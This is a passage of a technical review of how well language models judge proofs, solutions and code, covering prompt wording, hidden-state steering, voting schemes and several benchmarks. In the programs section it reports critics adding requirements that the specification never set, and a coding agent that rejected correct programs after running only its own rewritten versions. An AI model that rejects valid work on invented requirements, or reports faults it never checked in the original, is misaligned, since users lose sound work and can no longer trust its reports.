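The wording of the prompt alone can greatly change how often a critic rejects answers. Lin and colleagues tested the small model Vicuna-13b on a set of answers, 51.63% of which were wrong. It rejected 22.04% of the answers when prompted for only a verdict, but 4.8% when prompted for an analysis first. Even if every rejection under the second prompt was correct, the model caught only about 9% of the wrong answers.

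Other models hardly respond to such prompts. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested a strongly worded request to judge mathematical solutions leniently. The request lowered false rejections by 13.9 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B and by 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B, but had no clear effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Two Gemma models responded to neither leniency nor strictness prompts, and the main experiment excluded them.

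In that experiment, before judging, the critic saw a finished exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. This shifted the criterion *c* toward leniency for all three remaining models under all five wordings of the prompt, but the researchers found no reliable change in d′. They note that their test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in *c*, so it could have missed a small improvement. The added leniency was mostly welcome, since 41 of the 50 false rejections they checked by hand (all from Ministral) were plainly mistaken.

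*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for strictness inside the model. Its critics read a mathematical solution step by step, wrote a paragraph about each step, and named the first wrong one. The paper calls a mistake under-critical when the critic accepts a faulty solution and over-critical when it rejects a sound one. The researchers suspected that the critic was already leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step before writing about it.

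To test this, they had the critic judge each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times and kept the solutions where it found the error in only some runs. They then compared the critic's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text, at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step. They used the average difference between the runs that found the error and the runs that missed it as a "strict" direction. They built a "lenient" direction in the same way from sound solutions.

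Adding these directions to the hidden states while the critic worked changed its verdicts. With Qwen3-8B on one set of mathematics problems, the strict direction cut under-critical mistakes by up to 33.3%, and the lenient direction cut over-critical ones by up to 56.5%. The critiques also changed. In one case, the unmodified critic repeated faulty algebra and approved it. With the strict direction added, it redid the algebra, got x + 59 where the solution had x + 44, and rejected the step. Shifting the cut-off alone wouldn't produce the right answer, so the strict direction probably makes the critic somewhat more careful as well as stricter.

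Even so, applying one direction to every solution improved one kind of verdict but worsened the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden states whether a solution was correct, and used its prediction to choose the direction. Together with a few other refinements, this raised Qwen3-8B's balanced F1 on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with human-labelled errors, from 69.9 to 72.3.

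A stricter prompt was less selective, making the model reject more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones. On competition problems, telling the same model (this time with extended reasoning on) to be more critical raised its TNR from 12.8% to 18.0% and lowered its TPR from 94.0% to 78.6%.

### Judging the same answer several times

Language models generate text partly at random, so a critic can give different verdicts on the same answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, two Claude Opus models changed their verdict across three identical runs in about 1% of cases, while MiniMax's minimax-m2.5 did so in 16.8%. Consistency is only weak evidence that a critic is accurate, because a critic that accepts every answer is also perfectly consistent.

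The obvious way to combine several runs is a majority vote. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as independent runs are added, provided that each run is clearly more likely to be right than wrong. It also warns that agreement between runs doesn't show that a language model meets this condition.

A lenient critic fails the condition on many wrong answers. If it accepted each wrong answer with a probability of 62%, independently on each pass, a majority vote of nine passes would accept 77% of them, so voting would make it more lenient. In practice, voting tends to have little effect on error detection. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting left a critic's performance on olympiad proofs almost unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues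 took a vote of eight on competition problems, TPR rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, but TNR rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

Huang and colleagues prefer a harsher rule they call pessimistic verification, which accepts an answer only if every pass accepts it. In theory, this is very effective against leniency. If a critic accepts 95% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones on each pass, then after eight independent passes it would accept a correct answer with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and a wrong one with probability 0.62⁸, or 2%.

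With real critics, the rule lowers TPR and raises TNR less than it would if the passes were independent. Kong and colleagues applied it with eight passes to a critic they had trained on expert annotations, using 94 proofs held out from its training. A single pass had a TPR of 81.4% and a TNR of 77.0%. Eight independent passes would have given a TPR of 19% and a TNR of almost 100%, but the measured figures were 79.4% and 85.0%.

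The passes are not independent, because the same model reads the same text each time and is likely to overlook the same flaws. Repetition therefore helps only with answers on which the critic's verdict varies between passes. Suppose that out of 100 wrong answers, a critic always accepts 55, always rejects 31, and accepts the remaining 14 half the time. A single pass accepts 62 of them on average, as before. Requiring eight acceptances rejects almost all of the 14 but none of the 55, so false acceptance falls from 62% to 55%, not to the 2% that independent passes would give.

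More passes therefore stop helping at some point. Nie and colleagues used the share of rejecting votes as a score and set the cut-off so that the critic would discard no more than 5% of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120b on competition-level problems, the TNR was 38.4%, and adding votes eventually brought no further improvement. The TNR rose to 70.4% when they had the model search different parts of a solution for possible errors and then check each suspected error separately.

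Huang and colleagues also had the model check the whole proof in the first pass and smaller and smaller pieces in later passes. On 1,000 olympiad-level solutions, this raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 76.8% to 83.3% but lowered its TPR from 91.7% to 85.0%.

Some of that apparent loss comes from bad labels. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs labelled correct that GPT-5 had rejected under this procedure. Nine contained critical errors that the benchmark's annotators had missed, nine had minor faults, and only two of the rejections were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 rejections were baseless. As critics improve, rejecting a proof on a single objection will expose more labelling mistakes, and each one will lower the critic's score.

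## How well do the strongest models judge hard work?

The strongest models tested in 2026 still make many mistakes when judging university-level proofs. Even GPT-5.5 accepted about a quarter of the flawed proofs in AdvancedMathBench and rejected about a fifth of the sound ones. On short programs, most recent models catch nearly every bug, and their main error is rejecting code that works.

### Proofs that divide a critic

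AdvancedMathBench, published by Kong and colleagues in July 2026, takes its problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a contest for college students. Several leading models wrote proofs, and a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged each proof several times. The researchers dropped problems whose proofs it always accepted, along with individual proofs that were easy for it to judge, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training then removed malformed proofs and labelled the remaining 888.

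The experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction or a little more justification would fix. The two can be hard to tell apart. One problem is to prove that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. Suppose a proof shows that a shortest curve must be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists. One grader might call this error recoverable because the proof only omits a standard fact, while another might call it fatal because the statement hasn't been proved.

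Each critic gets two scores. The first is based only on its verdicts. For the second, gpt-oss-120b compares the critic's written analysis with the experts' to check whether the critic found the right errors for the right reasons. With the experts' analysis as an answer key, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

Here are seven of the eleven models, each at its highest reasoning setting. The TPR and TNR come from verdicts alone:

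| Model | Own proofs, undergraduate | Own proofs, doctoral | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1, verdicts | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
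| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best score when reasons count, though its lead of 0.2 points over GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.8 came second at writing undergraduate proofs but last of the eleven models on verdicts. That last place depends on the scoring formula, since its balanced accuracy of 67.2% is slightly above GPT-5.2's 66.0%.

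Checking the reasons also narrows the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's TNR falls by a quarter, from 73.3% to 55.1%, while Opus 4.8's falls only from 37.9% to 35.0%. Opus 4.8 rejects few proofs, but when it rightly rejects an invalid one, it has usually found the real fault.

These figures don't measure how often a critic would pass bad proofs in ordinary use. Kong and colleagues kept proofs that Intern-S2 judged differently from one run to the next, and Intern-S2 is a lenient critic, accepting 61% of the invalid proofs in the final set. If one lenient model sometimes accepts a flawed proof, another is probably more likely to accept it than most flawed proofs.

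### Better provers are harsher critics

To find out why good provers can be poor critics, Kong and colleagues classified the mistakes of GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation, or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

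Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as circular arguments, false claims and unjustified leaps. Another 25 had structural errors, such as unfinished arguments. Structural errors account for only 2 of the 94 failures among GPT-5.5's own proofs. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that avoids an error when writing will not necessarily notice it when reading. The counts fit that conclusion but can't measure how often GPT-5.5 misses structural errors, since they leave out the ones it caught.

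They also compared proof writing with proof judging on 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both tests, with 91 proofs to judge. Across the eleven models, proof-writing scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the TNR, −0.49 with the TPR, and only 0.21 with balanced F1, using the judging scores that check reasons. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs but also tended to reject more valid ones, and the two effects largely cancelled out in balanced F1.

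GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. It wrote the best proofs on these 31 problems but accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs it judged. Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors but accepted 96.5% of the valid proofs, and it had a higher balanced F1 than GPT-5.5 (63.3 versus 58.0). GLM-5.2, a middling prover, had the highest score, 68.1. With so few proofs and models, the exact ranking means little, but the results fit the earlier calculation that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ mainly in strictness.

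If strictness is a large part of the problem, showing a model how strict experts are should help, and it did. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 held-out proofs, its single-pass balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.9. Rewarding the model for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts worked better than rewarding verdicts alone. The model's training proofs probably included other attempts at the same problems, which would have given it an advantage.

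### Olympiad proofs

Critics look much better in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026), which tested six models on three sets of model-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs. Two of the sets used a scale of 0 to 7, on which only a 7 counted as correct. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting.

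The small open models were less consistent than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When each critic judged the same proof three times, the small models' three verdicts all matched less often, by up to about 25 percentage points. The small models also accepted flawed proofs more often, by an average of 13.3 points, but rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate as the larger models.

The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt gave minimal instructions, another used a points-based marking scheme, and a third required a strict check of every step. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice the difference between the best and worst models. It made critics reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a critic working one step at a time can miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap.

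One of two common failures in the critiques that accepted flawed proofs was to repeat the flawed step and approve it. Suppose a proof states that *a* is less than *c* and *b* is less than *c*, and concludes that *a* is less than *b*. A critic making this mistake restates the inequalities and the conclusion without checking whether the conclusion follows.

In the other failure, the critic silently repairs the proof. If a proof about all whole numbers deals only with the even ones, the critic may prove the result for odd numbers itself and then accept the proof. The critic now has a complete argument for a true theorem, but the proof it was asked to judge is still incomplete. In the study's example, gpt-oss-120b supplied a missing justification instead of reporting that the proof had left cases out. A model that is better at mathematics can repair more proofs, so mathematical skill alone won't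 prevent this failure.

Naik and colleagues turned the habit of repairing proofs to their advantage. One of their new prompts tells the critic to look for changes that would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it finds any. They had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts like this one, each aimed at a different kind of error. With twelve such prompts, gpt-oss-120b identified all but three of the errors in 140 flawed proofs at least once. (GPT-5 Mini had identified these errors beforehand with the help of reference solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions.)

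Rejecting a proof if any of the twelve prompts rejects it would discard too many correct proofs, because some prompts alone reject more than a third of them. The final method therefore makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the proof sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeating a single prompt twelve times helped less, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt barely helped. Different prompts make the critic look in different places, so its calls are less likely to miss the same flaws.

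### Grading instead of judging

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors chosen to lower the score by a certain number of points out of seven. Experts graded the 48 resulting solutions. Models were then asked to grade them too, rather than judge them correct or incorrect.

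The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It penalizes large differences much more than small ones. The human experts reached 0.76 with each other. None of the 20 models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best of the 14 models tested without either scored 0.53.

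The answer key also made most models grade too generously, whereas they mostly graded too harshly without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1.2 to 1.3 points too many with the key and 0.4 to 0.6 too few without it, depending on its reasoning setting. Perhaps a marking scheme encourages models to find the things it lists as earning points.

A critic whose grades differ from the experts' can still give correct verdicts. If the experts give a solution 5 and the model gives it 2, they disagree badly about partial credit but agree that the solution is flawed. Ospanov and colleagues couldn't have learned much from verdicts, because 42 of the 48 solutions had planted errors, and a critic that rejected everything would have been right about all 42.

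### The same critics on different proofs

That study differs in its use of grades, but this can't explain the gap between the results of Kong and colleagues and those of Naik and colleagues, because both groups asked for verdicts. They also tested some of the same models. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 14%. On AdvancedMathBench, they accepted 35% and 51%. Extra reasoning can't explain the better olympiad results, since Gemini ran on its low reasoning setting there and on its highest for AdvancedMathBench.

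Filtering probably explains part of the gap. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a critic had given conflicting verdicts, and Naik and colleagues did not filter this way. The mathematics also differs, since an olympiad solution uses elementary tools in clever ways, while a university-level proof may invoke a theorem whose exact conditions the critic has to remember.

The two studies also define a correct proof differently. Naik and colleagues count a proof as incorrect if it loses even one point out of seven, so a critic that rejects proofs for small flaws is often right. Kong and colleagues count a proof as valid if its only errors are recoverable, so a critic that rejects it for those errors is wrong. This may be one reason why GPT-5.2 does well in the olympiad study but accepts only 66.9% of the valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench.

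### Research problems

For research-level mathematics, the evidence is a few cases that experts examined closely. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it, over many rounds. The system entered the second round of FirstProof, a challenge of ten research problems without public solutions. The expert referees accepted six of its answers as correct apart from minor revisions, more than for any other team. On most problems, the critic helped filter out wrong proofs.

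On Problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim that the author model's cited sources didn't support. The researchers later gave GPT-5.5-Pro the submission again to review. It identified the weak part of the proof but recommended only minor revisions. It called for major revisions after seeing a human solution, and fully agreed that the claim was unproved only after reading the referees' reports.

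On Problem 3, by contrast, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees later found it correct apart from minor revisions.

The critic's memory of its earlier reviews changed its verdict on Problem 10. The main critic, which can see those reviews, accepted seven successive versions of the proof. A fresh copy without that history rejected each one, and the referees also judged the final version incomplete. Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured a similar leniency after showing critics a finished exchange of checking and repair. But here the critic had also spent several rounds asking for changes and seeing the author make them, so it may have come to regard its own list of objections as complete.

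*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a way to catch errors like the one in Problem 8. The test set had 21 proofs of research problems, most drawn from FirstProof, and ten of the proofs were invalid. A critic that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed contained false mathematics that looked rigorous and was unfamiliar to the model.

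In Sun's method, the critic must write out each step in more detail than the proof gives. It must say whether each fact comes from the proof, the literature, or basic background knowledge, and support any fact from the literature with a proof or a precise citation. The critic accepts the proof only if it can complete every step.

This method rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the eleven valid ones. One of those three assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't require it, so the critic left the step unverified. Sun blames such failures on the model's ignorance of a field's conventions. A human referee from another field might well have questioned the same step.

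### Programs

Many of the models that accept flawed proofs also readily reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) tested twelve models on short hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark contains 114 specifications, each with one correct design and one buggy one. Each model sees one design at a time and can't run it. Most of the bugs are mistakes models made while trying to write the design, and simulation confirmed every label.

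Seven of the twelve critics did as follows:

| Critic | Buggy designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 51% of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench but only 0.9% of these buggy designs. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures are 61% and 1.8%. Both models' tendency to accept wrong work therefore varies with the task.

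One likely reason is that a critic can detect a bug by tracing an input that produces the wrong output. A flawed proof, however, usually ends in a true statement, because the problem asked for a proof of something true. The critic can't refute the conclusion, so it has to find the bad step. Mahmud's prompt may also have made the critics stricter, since it warned them not to assume that valid syntax means correct behaviour.

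Mahmud found three common causes of false rejections. Critics misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those that determine how many bits a result has. They also added requirements that weren't in the specification and rejected legal features of a newer version of the language.

The order of the critic's output also mattered. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, and in 15 replies the critic gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, called a design correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR, which gives the opposite output. For the three models that benefited most, putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the logic in detail after the verdict didn't help, but telling them to do so before it brought the total gain to between 11 and 16 points.

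The benchmark also allows a fair comparison of natural and planted bugs, because 42 of the designs came with both kinds. Across all twelve critics, 28 of 504 verdicts (5.6%) missed a natural bug and 9 of 504 (1.8%) missed a planted one. Planted bugs were clearly easier to catch, but critics rarely missed either kind. The use of planted bugs therefore explains little of the gap between the near-perfect detection of bugs in code and the high acceptance of flawed proofs.

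Studies of ordinary software also find more false rejections than missed bugs, but the false rejection rate has fallen. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested five models, which rejected an average of 41.9% of correct Python programs when asked only for a verdict and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix any fault. When Farrag gave the same programs to six newer models and scored them in the same way, the averages were 14.9% and 20.3%. The models, settings and access methods all changed between the two studies, so better models may not explain the whole drop.

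The newer critics still differ widely in how often they reject programs labeled correct, even among programs that passed Farrag's first check of the labels. When asked for a verdict alone, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of these programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Farrag's closer check of the labels showed that many of these rejections were justified.

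Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and could execute code. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 supposedly correct ones (18.2%). Running the submitted program could have settled many of these cases, but the agent hardly ever did this. It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Even if the corrected version works, that doesn't show that the original was broken.

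## Does a right verdict mean that the critic found the error?

A critic that gives the right verdict often hasn't found the error. When the strongest critics of 2025 rejected flawed solutions to olympiad problems, they blamed the wrong step in more than a quarter of cases. A verdict has only two possible values, so a critic can reach the right one by luck or through a mistake of its own.

Take the pen question again. Pens cost $3, every fourth pen is free, and a customer wants 12. Suppose the generator counts 12 pens in step 1, charges for all of them in step 2, and multiplies 12 by $3 in step 3 to get $36. The error is in step 2. Here are four critiques that all end in "incorrect":

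| What the critic writes | Verdict | First wrong step | Reasons match an expert's | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 ignores the offer. Three pens are free, so the price is $27. | Right | Right | Yes | Right |
| Step 2 ignores the offer. Four pens are free, so the price is $24. | Right | Right | In part | Wrong |
| Step 3 is wrong because 12 × 3 is 38. | Right | Wrong | No | Wrong |
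| The price should be $27, so step 3 is wrong. | Right | Wrong | No | Right |

All four get full marks in a benchmark that scores only verdicts. The last three columns represent stricter tests, which sometimes give different results.

Luo and colleagues knew they were scoring only the verdict, but they argued that it could stand in for the quality of the analysis because earlier studies had found that sound written reasoning and right answers go together. But those studies tested models on solving problems, not on judging answers. A faulty calculation rarely produces the right number by accident, since it could produce any number, whereas a faulty critique has about an even chance of reaching the right verdict because there are only two options.

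In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used human raters to check whether right verdicts came with sound critiques. They had the open model Qwen2.5-72B judge solutions to 100 competition problems from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench. Graduate students in science and engineering then compared the model's critiques with reference solutions. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases. In 26.0% of all cases, or about a third of those with a right verdict, the verdict was right but the analysis was poor.

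"Poor" meant that the critic had missed the true error in a wrong solution, or had accepted a correct solution while calling one of its steps wrong. The second rule may be too harsh, because a solution can reach the right number through a bad step, and a critic that points this out is right. The study also can't show how often a good analysis ends in a wrong verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the raters checked only whether the analysis contradicted it, so a critic that approved every faulty step and then accepted the solution passed.

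### Naming the first wrong step

Luck helps much less when the critic has to say where a solution goes wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, number the steps of a mathematical solution from 0 and ask the critic for the first wrong step, or for −1 if there is none. On a flawed solution with eight steps, a critic that picks a step at random is right one time in eight. (It could do somewhat better by always picking an early step, because that is where many of the errors are.)

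They have the critic identify only the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give false results.

One item asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The generator correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then applies the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads towards 28° instead of the correct answer, 152°. The critic in the published example, QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the identity with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and identified the step with the error. A critic that only solved the problem and got 152° could have given the right verdict without finding the error.

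*ProcessBench* has 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. Three to five experts marked each solution, and *ProcessBench* dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. The score is balanced F1, using the stricter TNR, which requires the critic to identify the exact step containing the error. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9, and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9. Both did worse on harder problems. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

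The experts also found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer. The share was 18.8% on the competition set MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Labelling a solution correct because its final answer is right therefore seldom overlooks faulty reasoning on GSM8K's school word problems, but does so about half the time on Omni-MATH.

Experts also find it hard to locate errors, even with a reference solution. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. So critics probably chose defensible locations in some of the cases scored as wrong.

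*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder version of the test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions. Annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, scored 2.5 here because it accepted almost everything.

In one version of the task, the critic labels every step. The same labels then yield both a verdict (the solution is wrong if any step is wrong) and a first wrong step, so the only thing that changes between the two scores is the marking. The rates below follow from the balanced accuracy and balanced F1 that Pandit and colleagues report for each:

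| Critic | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions rejected at the right step | Share of right rejections that named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 80% | 51% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 58% | 17% | 30% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost equally good at catching flawed solutions when scored on their verdicts, but they are 17 points apart when scored on whether they locate the error. Scoring by location instead of verdict lowers GPT-5's balanced F1 from 89.5 to 75.7.

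A critic can give the wrong location either by objecting to a sound step or by missing the first error and catching only a later consequence of it. In the first case, a false alarm produced the right verdict. The second is a lesser failure, since the critic did find something wrong, but the scores don't separate the two.

Scores also depended on how the question was asked. GPT-5 scored 75.7 when asked to label every step, but 69.7 when asked directly for the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored about 10 points lower with the direct question, while some weaker critics scored higher. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labelling every step forces a closer reading, which helps only critics that can make use of it.

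The critics in that table date from 2025. The newest work on both benchmarks, from May 2026, concerns small models. Zhou and colleagues use a method that shifts a critic's hidden states towards strictness or leniency. They report that on *Hard2Verify*, Qwen3-8B scored 2.2 points higher with this method than with a vote among repeated judgments, and used a seventh of the computing.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. Across five reasoning tasks, the models of the time generally struggled to find mistakes, even clear-cut ones. But they could often fix a mistake once they were told where it was, and letting them go back to that point improved their results on all five tasks.

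A critic that is shown a correct solution may still fail to find the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) tested whether models could locate a student's error when given the reference solution.

### Valid but unusual solutions

People can disagree about what counts as an error in an Olympiad proof. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) avoids this problem by using problems no harder than linear equations and a program that checks every step exactly. For the equation 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the ordinary solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then subtracts 7, and divides by 2 to get x = −6. An unusual solution first doubles both sides, giving 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, and reaches the same answer. The critic has to say whether the final answer is right, whether every step is valid, and where the first invalid step is.

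Three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning, rejected 2% to 8% of the valid solutions on the ordinary routes. On the unusual routes, they rejected 76% to 85%. Their accuracy at naming the first wrong step, or saying that there was none, was 14% to 24%.

Suspicion would be reasonable for two of the six kinds of detour, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression that contains x. Both can introduce false solutions, and the worked solutions had to check for false solutions at the end. These two kinds make up only about a third of the unusual routes. Even if gpt-oss-20b rejected all of them, it must also have rejected more than 60% of the harmless ones, such as doubling both sides.

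Among solutions that took unusual routes, gpt-oss-20b rejected 72% of those with a real error that led to a wrong answer, but it also rejected 76% of those with no error, so it wasn't telling the two apart. It correctly identified the step with the error in only 23% of the flawed solutions. Most of its right verdicts on flawed solutions came from its tendency to reject unfamiliar algebra.

The suspicion of unusual routes also affected questions that a critic could settle by substituting the answer into the equation. Some items contain a false step but end in the right answer. One goes from 2x + 7 = −5 to 2x = −10, instead of 2x = −12, and then correctly states x = −6. Asked only whether the final answer was right, gpt-oss-20b was correct on 97% of such items when the route was ordinary and on 68% when it was unusual, although checking x = −6 takes one line in either case.

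Training on unusual solutions with written explanations raised the share of valid unusual solutions that gpt-oss-20b accepted from 24% to 95%. But the trained model rejected fewer of the unusual solutions that had a false step and a right answer (57%, down from 72%), and it became less accurate on ordinary solutions. The models are small and the set of unusual solutions is artificial, so the rates won't carry over to stronger critics. Still, the rejection of valid unusual solutions resembles GPT-5.5's rejection of valid university-level proofs over harmless conventions.

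### Checking the reasons

A critic can blame the right step for the wrong reason. The critic that miscounted the free pens did this, and so would a critic that blamed step 2 for bad spelling. A benchmark can test the reason by comparing the critic's analysis with an expert's. When Kong and colleagues did so for the proofs in AdvancedMathBench, balanced F1 fell by an average of 9 points.

This test comes closest to measuring whether the critic understood the error, but it takes a lot of work. Experts have to write an analysis of every flawed answer, and then a person or another model has to decide whether the critic's explanation describes the same flaw. The test can also unfairly penalize a critic that finds a real flaw the expert missed.

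It still assumes that the critique gives the reason for the verdict. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this is always true. When they read Qwen3-8B's failures on *ProcessBench*, they found that the written checks mostly defended a verdict the model seemed to have reached already. In one correct solution, the model rejected the step that computed the area of a rectangle measuring 4 yards by 5. Its stated reason was that the diagram didn't make clear which side was which, though that makes no difference to the area. If a critic reaches its verdict before finding reasons for it, a right verdict can come with bad reasons even when the model did detect the error internally.

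### Scoring the correction

Tang and colleagues' *RealCritic* judges a critique by the correction it leads to. The model critiques a given solution and then writes a corrected one, and it scores a point only if the corrected solution ends in the right answer. The 2,093 questions come from eight existing tests, five in mathematics and three multiple-choice tests that are mostly about science. About half of the given solutions are correct, so a model that changes nothing scores about 50%.

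The researchers took each wrong solution from the strongest generator that had failed the question, because its errors come with more reasoning to examine. They preferred to take correct solutions from weak generators, whose work is often muddled even when the answer is right.

These are the average scores for six models of 2024. "Solving directly" means answering the same questions without seeing a solution first:

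| Model | Solving directly | After self-critique | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

In cross-critique, every model beat the 50% it would have scored by changing nothing. GPT-4o beat it by only 5.1 points, because its results varied widely by subject. It finished with 84.6% right answers on GSM8K but 30.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it spoiled correct solutions more often than it repaired wrong ones.

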